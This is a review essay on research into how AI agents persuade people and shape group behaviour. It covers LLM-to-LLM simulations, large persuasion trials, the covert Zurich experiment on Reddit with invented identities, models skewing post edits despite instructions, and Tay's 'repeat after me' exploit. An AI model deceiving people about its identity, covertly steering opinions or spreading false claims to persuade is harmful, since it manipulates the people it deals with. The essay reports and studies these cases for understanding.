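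Models also differ in how readily they conform to their peers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked agents yes-or-no questions about subjects such as green energy, told them what percentage of their peers disagreed, and asked for a final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could change its answer when fewer than half did. The direction of the change, from yes to no or from no to yes, also mattered. The agents saw no arguments, so the study tested conformity rather than persuasion. Both models date from 2024, and their thresholds may not apply to newer ones.

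Researchers can help control for a model's own leanings by choosing a neutral subject for debate. Cau and colleagues used the question of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, which has no agreed factual answer and little political content. Agents heard an argument and could accept, reject or ignore it, and a fixed rule then moved their opinion by one point or left it unchanged. Opinions converged more easily when agents with different views had more contact, as earlier research would suggest. Even with this neutral subject, the two models differed in how much they responded to information about their neighbours' opinions.

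### Whether simulated persuasion applies to people

Several of these simulations begin with real data, such as a Twitter network or the profiles of real users. This makes them more realistic, but validating them requires comparing their results with data that the researchers didn't use to build them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues leave this to future work. Orlando and colleagues plan to compare their agents with data from real campaigns, and already note that the agents' tactics resemble those of real influence operations. But the language models were probably trained on many descriptions of such operations, so the agents may be imitating those descriptions.

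A more demanding test is to simulate an experiment whose result is known. For example, a simulation of Facebook's 2012 turnout banner should show turnout rising by about a quarter of a percentage point. Ideally the result would be unpublished, because the language model might have learned a published one in training. If a simulation passed many such tests, its predictions about new situations would deserve some trust, but less for long campaigns if all the tests simulated short experiments.

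For now, one agent persuading another is weak evidence that it could persuade a person. An agent has to process every post in its input and is then prompted for its opinion, whereas people scroll past most posts and many never see a campaign's posts at all. Language models are also prone to sycophancy. When the same model plays both sides, the persuader may write the kind of argument that the target is most likely to accept. A simulated user has no friends outside the simulation and loses nothing by changing its mind.

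Some of these differences may make the simulations understate the risk. For example, a model with a strong pull towards a particular answer may be harder to persuade than a person who has never thought about the subject. Simulated audiences can also be somewhat informative about real ones, since El and Zou found that people slightly preferred sales pitches from a model trained on simulated customers. But a preference between two texts is much easier to simulate than months of contact with an account that someone has come to trust.

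Mehdizadeh and Hilbert make no claims about how people behave, and Probine and colleagues warn against using language models as stand-ins for people without independent validation. The simulation results apply more directly to platforms such as Moltbook, where many users are language models. But most agents there have memories, different owners and different instructions, whereas the simulated groups usually consist of copies of one model.

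## Experiments on whether AI agents change people's opinions

To test whether a language model can change someone's opinion, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, let them chat with a model that argues for it, and then ask again. They randomly assign other people to a neutral chat or no chat, to measure how much opinions would have changed anyway. Tens of thousands of people have taken part, and one chat can typically move political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. It is much less certain that an agent on a social platform could get people to have such a chat.

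### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran what is probably the largest set of these trials, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with the control group. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of a GPT-4o chat remained.

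The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences, both did worse than that basic instruction. Information about the individual participant added only 0.43 points on average. Agents may therefore gain little from adapting their arguments to each person, although the trials didn't test what an agent could learn about someone over months.

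Training made a bigger difference for small models. The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model privately, without the safeguards that large AI companies add.

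The same method made the Llama models slightly less accurate, although it did not reward false claims. Accuracy also fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to give facts. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it. Another language model, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims across all the trials as accurate.

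The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it produced more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The total number of claims affected persuasion, but the number of false ones had no additional effect. Perhaps a model runs out of accurate facts when it has to produce many of them quickly. If so, developers could in principle make a model more truthful without making it much less persuasive, but an operator who checks only persuasion would have no reason to do this.

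### Trials during elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with a model changes people's preferences for candidates, which may be firmer than their opinions about policies. In trials about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds but changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

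Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the effect might differ in a real campaign. Some people would be more suspicious of an account that approached them uninvited, and others wouldn't realise that it was trying to persuade them. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides, even when instructed to be truthful, because they have better information about some subjects than others.

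### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who had strong reasons to do well. They matched each participant with a model or a human persuader, without saying which. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, top finishers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The elite debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time, and the best of them could win up to £1,000.

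| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

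The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The gap would probably be somewhat smaller in practice, because the human persuaders in the trial couldn't paste in prepared text.

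Nearly 300 words would be a long reply on most social platforms. An agent that writes short comments would probably lose its lead over champion debaters, but the evidence suggests it would still argue about as well as they do, and its operator could run thousands of copies. Readers may also miss its false claims, since participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

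Two earlier trials found no advantage for AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot that argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second trial, with three issues and 5,267 people, real campaign advertisements did at least as well as a newer chatbot.

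The results may differ because of how the chatbots argued. Chen and colleagues told theirs to build rapport, listen and show vulnerability, which resembles the deep canvassing that performed poorly in the 2025 trials. Their chatbots typically wrote under 300 words in a whole conversation, about as much as the later models wrote in one reply. The studies also used different comparisons, and a polished video that researchers chose for its large effect is harder to outperform than messages from most strangers.

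In the first of these trials, the chatbot presented itself as a human to half the people who talked with it and as an AI to the rest. This made no measurable difference to how persuasive it was, which suggests that labelling agents as AI might inform people without protecting them much from persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. The canvassers in this trial came from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a fairly easy decision, so the result is weak evidence about larger donations or votes.

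These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers asked participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that the AI changed people's opinions, because participants who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer months later.

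### Several agents against one person

An AI swarm would put many voices behind the same opinion, but experiments on whether this persuades people are small. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five agents. Comments from participants who faced three or five agents suggest that a wish to belong to the group helped change their opinions. But with five agents, more people rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. If the groups were of equal size, each had only about 31 people, so this result could easily be chance. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that adding accounts always increases influence.

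Experiments with robots have also produced mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews several, including versions of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often repeated a group's plainly wrong answers. One team found no significant conformity to robots, while another found that people did conform. In a third experiment, children conformed but adults tended to resist. People could see that these groups were machines, whereas synthetic consensus depends on hiding that. A swarm that passed for human might have more influence than the robots did.

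In another experiment the paper describes, people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. One operator could stage the same thing in a public thread using two accounts, with one slowly coming to agree with the other. Readers wouldn't have to join a conversation, which might avoid some of the difficulty of getting people to talk to an agent.

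### The secret experiment on Reddit

The participants in these conversation trials had agreed to take part in a study, but researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know about the experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Vivian Ho (2025). Simon Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, and checked each comment before posting it.

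The accounts posted more than a thousand comments without disclosing that AI had written them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of their invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These identities make the experiment a clear case of manipulation, because readers may have treated a made-up story of an assault as evidence.

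People on the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. This figure deserves little weight because the draft had not been peer reviewed and the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive AI or human comments. They compared the AI comments with those of ordinary users, who may have written in a hurry or cared little about changing anyone's mind. Deltas also don't show whether the new opinions lasted, or whether good arguments or invented experiences changed people's minds.

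The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators announced the experiment to the forum in late April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and said it was issuing formal legal demands against the researchers. The university defended its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

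The experiment's best evidence may be about detection. Dozens of undeclared AI accounts argued with people for four months on a well-moderated forum, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. A person approved every comment, so the accounts were not autonomous agents, but readers could not have known this. The forum is also unusually favourable to persuasion, since its users ask strangers to argue with them.

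### Edits that change a post's direction

In the trials described so far, someone told the model what to argue. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) looks for influence that occurs without such instructions. The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, studied tools that polish people's posts, such as one that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. They gave nine language models human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics and told them to turn these into better posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning.

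Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit. The main analysis includes only posts that stayed on the same side of the issue, because people would probably notice and reject an edit that reversed their opinion. For example, it would include a post that moved from 0.6 to 0.7, but not one that moved from 0.4 to 0.6.

The models changed the direction of posts despite their instructions, mostly in similar ways across companies. They tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty, according to a press release by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. The opinions models gave when asked did not always predict these changes. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly,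 but their edits pushed posts against it.

Some of these shifts in opinion may be a matter of tone. When Google's Gemma model improved tweets, it moved them towards "in favour" on both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and on every other topic except atheism. A model that makes everything sound more positive could produce that pattern without any consistent political leaning. The researchers checked their scoring by telling the models to adopt various ideologies, and the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the software can detect a real change of opinion, but not that a human reader would notice the smaller ones. The researchers recommend repeating the analysis with human participants.

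To get from edited posts to public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people stay partly attached to their starting opinions. Suppose that everyone has the same stubbornness *s*, influence between people is balanced, and an AI edits every post by moving it a fraction *p* of the way towards some fixed opinion. If *b* is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once, the average opinion eventually shifts by

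b × (1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × p).

For example, suppose opinions start at an average of 0.45 and the AI moves each post 20% of the way towards 0.70. The first round of edits raises the average post by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If *s* is 0.3, the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.08, to 0.53, so a population that was slightly against something ends up slightly in favour. The rise would be 0.16 if *s* were 0.1 and 0.04 if it were 0.5. The edits add up because people absorb the altered opinions and write new posts that reflect them, which the AI then edits too.

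The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with changes based on Gemma's actual edits. When 60% of users had the AI edit all their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the effect of a single edit. This is the most extreme result, and like the earlier simulation results, it depends heavily on how stubborn people are.

The study by Tsirtsis and colleagues is the most direct evidence so far that AI could influence opinion without anyone intending it, but it measured only text, not people's opinions. The press release's title therefore claims more than the study shows. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing with an opinionated model changed the views people expressed, which makes an effect on opinion more plausible. They also call for a large study of real users on a platform.

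A platform's instructions to its AI model can also introduce bias. X has a button that asks its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. Researchers reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok supported the post's position in 35% of its statements about the posts supporting abortion rights and in more than half of its statements about the posts opposing them. The researchers traced most of the difference to one instruction, which asked for insights that challenge "mainstream narratives". When they removed it, they could no longer detect a clear bias.

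That instruction doesn't mention abortion, and X may never have considered how it would affect that topic. It looks like a good example of a misspecified goal. The posts were from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the result may not apply to everything Grok explains.

### Getting people into the conversation

On a real platform, people can ignore an agent, and most probably will. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what it costs to get their attention. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and 55 people did. With computing included, each conversation cost $3.68. In their first trial, a conversation had won over about 5 people in 100 when measured five weeks later, so the cost per persuaded person would be

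$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74.

Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that cost at $100 for ordinary video advertising.

Chatbots look cheaper in this comparison, but mainly because of one assumption. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a trial would survive in real life. They used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that chatbots would keep their full effect. The experts' median answer was 14%. With that figure, an advertisement would win over 0.7% of viewers, and at $50 per thousand views it would cost

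$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7

per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates.

Reaching enough people was also difficult. The advertisement that offered $1 appeared to 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each of the 73 moved by 12.9 points, the immediate effect in the 2026 trials, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.11 points. If the effect then faded to 1.9 points, as it did in those trials, the average would fall below 0.02 points.

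An agent on a social platform doesn't have to advertise, however, because it can reply to people who are already discussing the subject. Chen and colleagues put computing costs at about $0.05 per conversation, so each persuaded person would cost about $1 without advertising if the effect were the same. The real cost is probably higher, because an uninvited reply may get one irritated answer or none, and platforms can limit or remove accounts that write to too many strangers.

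An agent can also choose whom to approach. This may help it persuade people, despite the finding that using personal information to word an argument adds little. In the 2026 trials, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. An agent could look for people who say they are undecided, or for forums like r/changemyview where people ask for arguments. This audience is limited, and it may also hear from the other side's agents.

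An agent can also come back. Suppose that a conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of any shift remains a month later. If the agent returned every month and each conversation worked as well as the first, the shift still present just before each new conversation would approach

(10 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points.

The effect of a single conversation would be 4 points after one month and, at the same rate of decay, almost zero after six. Later conversations might persuade less because the agent would already have used its best arguments, or more if the person had come to trust it. Chen and colleagues expect trust to make chatbots more persuasive over time. The 2026 trials used only strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect.

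## Experiments on how AI agents change relationships and group behaviour

An agent can affect a group without changing anyone's opinion. It might, for example, make people more patient with one another or take up time they would have spent together. To study this, researchers put machines into groups and observe what the people do. The earlier experiments used simple programs or scripted robots, which makes it easier to identify what caused the results. Language models are closer to the agents people meet on social platforms, but fewer experiments have used them so far.

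### How random moves helped a group

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online to play a colour game. Each session had a network of 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple, could change at any time, and saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. The goal was for no two neighbours anywhere in the network to have the same colour. Everyone earned more if the group reached this goal sooner, and nobody earned a bonus if it took longer than five minutes.

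Groups can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Ann will clash with someone whichever colour she picks, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Ben. If Ann switches to orange anyway, she clashes with her orange neighbour, Cal, instead. But if Cal has no purple neighbours, he can turn purple and end the clash.

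In 180 of the 230 sessions, the researchers replaced three players with bots without telling the other players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour that was least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied where they placed the bots: in positions with many neighbours, in positions with few neighbours, or at random.

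Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. With well-connected bots that made 10% of their choices at random, groups solved 17 of 20, and the median fell to 103 seconds. These bots also shortened clashes between people who had no direct connection to a bot. Bots in the same positions that never chose at random reduced the number of clashes but made the people around them less likely to try an odd move, so the remaining clashes lasted longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time destabilised the whole network.

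Of the nine combinations, only this one differed clearly from groups without bots. The difference became more certain after the researchers allowed for how hard each network was to solve, so the benefit is probably real, but it is much less clear that 10% is the right amount of randomness in general. The bots also filled 15% of the positions, including the best-connected ones, whereas an agent on a social platform would have to earn a well-connected position.

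People were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were noisier. A platform that kept only the bots people rated most highly would have removed the ones that helped most. Training an agent on users' approval can therefore make it worse for a group, even when nobody is manipulating anyone.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a later experiment in which bots changed who was connected to whom. In 64 networks, 1,024 people played a public-goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each player is tempted to let the others do so. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Even a single bot could increase cooperation. A bot that can steer people towards generous partners could presumably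 also steer them away from someone its operator wanted to isolate.

### Remarks and rebukes

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), groups of three people and a small humanoid robot built railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds. If one member failed, the whole group failed that round. At the end of each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark (such as a personal story, a joke or an admission about itself), made a neutral remark about the task, or stayed silent.

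People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 in groups with the neutral robot and 120 in groups with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between people rather than with the robot. They also rated their groups as more positive and more fun, but not more supportive. The analysis covered 153 people in 51 groups, and most of them barely knew one another beforehand, so the robot's remarks may have worked mainly as an icebreaker.

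The robot's admissions of weakness affected people even though they could all see it was a robot. The iLands agent made a similar appeal when it pleaded for US$20. An agent's show of vulnerability can therefore help a group relax together or put pressure on one of its members, depending on the agent's goal.

Help from a machine can also replace help from people. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes an experiment with teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot that encouraged the outsider. The outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer signs of listening, such as "mm-hm". An agent that welcomes every newcomer to a forum might likewise make the regulars less responsive to newcomers.

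In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Kevin Munger (2016) tested whether a stranger's rebuke could reduce racist abuse on Twitter. He selected 242 users who had aimed a racist slur at someone, leaving out anyone who clearly wasn't a white man. He used Twitter accounts to tell 191 of them that such language hurts real people. He called these accounts bots, but he ran them himself, so they were closer to sockpuppets. Each account had a cartoon profile picture of either a white or a black man, and either about 500 purchased followers or almost none.

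Only the white accounts with many followers clearly reduced the use of the slur. The users they messaged used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week than users who received no message, and 0.11 fewer times a day over the first month. After two months Munger could no longer detect an effect. Among the 84 users who showed a real name or photo, a rebuke from a black account with few followers increased the use of the slur, although this comparison involved few people.

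Only three users accused the accounts of being bots. The accounts hid who was behind them, and their effect depended on their false identities. Few people would object to reducing abuse, but someone could use the same method to encourage it.

### The cost of disclosure

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested what happens when people know their partner is a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by defecting. Some played with another person and some with a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half of them truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

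Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with other people, mainly because cooperation between people broke down over time. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, or roughly five moves in 50 rounds, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Participants also cooperated less with people whom the researchers had falsely labelled as bots, and the effect of the label lasted throughout the game. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

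The penalty doesn't appear in every experiment. Shirado and Christakis repeated the colour game with 340 more people and marked the helpful bots with a "B". Groups took 153 seconds to solve it instead of 103, according to the supplementary information for their 2017 paper. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 sessions of each kind, a real slowdown could easily have gone undetected. The partner-choosing bots in their 2020 experiment also worked when people knew they were bots.

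A likely explanation is that disclosure does the most harm when cooperating with the machine is risky. Players in the colour game all wanted the same result and lost nothing by working with a bot, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player who trusts the wrong partner ends up worse off. This would also fit the finding by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot persuaded people equally well whether it claimed to be a human or an AI, because an argument can be convincing even to someone who doesn't trust its source. Rewards and penalties may help where trust is missing. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) cites an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which mixed groups overcame people's bias against machines only with both rewards and penalties.

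Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people might reasonably accept undisclosed machines in some settings to improve cooperation. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. But asking someone for permission to let a machine pass as human would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance.

The comparison with auditions seems weak for social platforms, because the screen protects musicians from prejudice, while a hidden agent might be trying to exploit the people it deceives. A policy of concealment could also make people suspicious of everyone. The experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because partners cooperated less with real people they took for bots. Still, the ten-point penalty is a real drawback of labelling rules, at least for agents that would have treated people well.

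### Suggested replies and suspicion

AI can also play a part in a relationship by helping one person write to another. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied "smart replies", the short answers that a messaging program offers for the user to click. They had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text and randomly chose which people would see Google's suggestions. People who saw the suggestions used them for about one message in seven.

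People whose partners used more smart replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. They also wrote more positively, even in messages they typed without help. The researchers randomly assigned access to smart replies, and nobody could see whether a partner had it, so this is fairly good evidence that using smart replies caused the better ratings.

*Suspected* use had the opposite association. The more strongly participants suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and likeable they found that partner, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. This is only a correlation, so people may dislike partners who seem to be using AI, or they may suspect AI use in partners they already find cold. Their guesses were only weakly related to actual use, so some people who wrote every word themselves were probably suspected and rated lower.

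*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people mainly mind the apparent lack of effort in AI-written messages. If so, suspicion that AI wrote a message would be more harmful between friends, where a message often matters because someone took the trouble to write it.

In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the researchers chose the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones did. Google's own suggestions, which tend to be cheerful, didn't make conversations detectably more positive than no suggestions. Nearly all of the difference came from people sending the suggested messages rather than merely seeing them. A platform could therefore make its users' conversations more negative by changing the messages it suggests.

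### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Some people have a relationship with the AI itself, including with companion characters such as Meta's. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind covered here. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

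The clearest randomised result is that changing how the chatbot sounded and responded affected how long people used it. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which is about 40% more than with text.

The effects on well-being are harder to interpret. At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended the study less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than those who used text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. These comparisons aren't purely randomised, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the voice and topic had affected.

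People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused these outcomes. They did adjust for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the explanation that heavy users were simply lonelier to begin with. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

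On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also saw slightly less of other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial with a comparison group, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

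These trials provide little evidence that brief daily use harms the average person. They are much less informative about people who talk to a companion for hours, since even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 28 minutes a day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. This is a plausible route to harm, but the relationship is predictive and doesn't show how the same people would have fared without the AI.

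### Language models as group members

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed language-model agents into text chats. The 786 participants worked in groups of three on a creative, ethical or analytical task. Each group had zero, one or two agents, and the agents were either supportive or contrarian. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI, or said they weren't sure.

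Participants labelled 32% of the agents and 28% of the humans as AI, which is little better than guessing. People who knew more about AI did no better. Software could tell the agents and humans apart very accurately from clues in the chats, but people relied on impressions such as speed and fluency, which had little to do with who was human.

The agents' manner affected trust far more than their identity did. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust averaged 5.57 for supportive agents, 5.47 for humans and 4.87 for contrarian agents. A developer who wants people to trust an agent therefore has a reason to make it agree with them, even when a group needs someone to point out a mistake. Yan and colleagues tested short tasks among strangers and measured how people judged each teammate, so their results don't show whether the agents changed how the humans treated one another.

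*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studies group behaviour more directly. Its 127 participants, recruited from Chinese universities, tried to agree on descriptions with their partners in groups where AI agents made up 0 to 75% of members. Some agents readily adopted other members' wording and others stuck to their own. The number of people in each condition, from 24 with no agents to 6 with 75% agents, is consistent with one 24-member group per condition, counting agents. If each condition had only one group, a single unusually influential person could cause a difference between conditions, and the experiment needs to be repeated with many more groups to test the claim in the title.

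The experiment in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) is closer to an online forum. It compares human-only discussions with threads that include either four generic agents or four agents with personas. All participants, including those in the human-only discussions, learned when they consented that AI might take part. This is a fair way to avoid deceiving people, but it may make them a little suspicious, so the comparison can't show how people behave when they assume everyone is human.

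### Undisclosed agents among friends

None of these experiments put an undisclosed agent into an existing friendship for months, which is the case that matters most for the concern about relationships. Most used strangers, and in the companion trials people knew they were talking to a chatbot, which didn't talk to their friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) comes closest. It describes an agent in group chats among people who already knew one another. The agent had its own name, picture and phone number, and a personality modelled on its builder. The other members came to treat it as a participant with some social standing, but the paper gives the builder's perspective on one agent, without a comparison group.

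Some effects might appear only in this setting. An agent could repeat to one friend what another had told it in confidence. It could also take over the small messages that keep a friendship going, as the robot seems to have done with the insiders' signs of listening. If friends later found out about the agent, they might start to doubt messages that a person had written. This is speculation, and an agent might equally well remind friends to call each other.

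The obvious experiment, secretly adding an AI agent to groups of friends, would deceive people about their friends for months, and an ethics board should refuse it. In a less deceptive version, researchers would ask whole groups of friends to agree that an agent might join at some point in the next year, add one to half the groups at random, and then compare how much people write to one another in groups with and without an agent. Participants would probably be suspicious at first, but that suspicion would be hard to sustain for a year.

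## What loosely instructed agents have done on real platforms

Companies and hobbyists have put AI accounts on real platforms without the safeguards of an experiment, and some have insulted, deceived or pestered people. The cases differ in what the operator asked for, what the software could do and who wanted the result, and some of the best-known cases don't involve loosely instructed agents.

### Tay and the posts it repeated

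Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company aimed it at people aged 18 to 24 and said it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Tay replied publicly to people who wrote to it and posted more than 90,000 times. Within a day it had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and abused feminists, and Microsoft took it offline.

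Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts. Tay would repeat a message if a user first wrote "repeat after me", and users exploited this to make it post slurs. Those posts are evidence of careless design, but they don't support the common claim that Tay learned racism from Twitter. In a post that wasn't dictated, Tay answered a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist by saying that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay might have picked this up from users that day or from the public text Microsoft had used to build it, but the post alone isn't enough to tell which.

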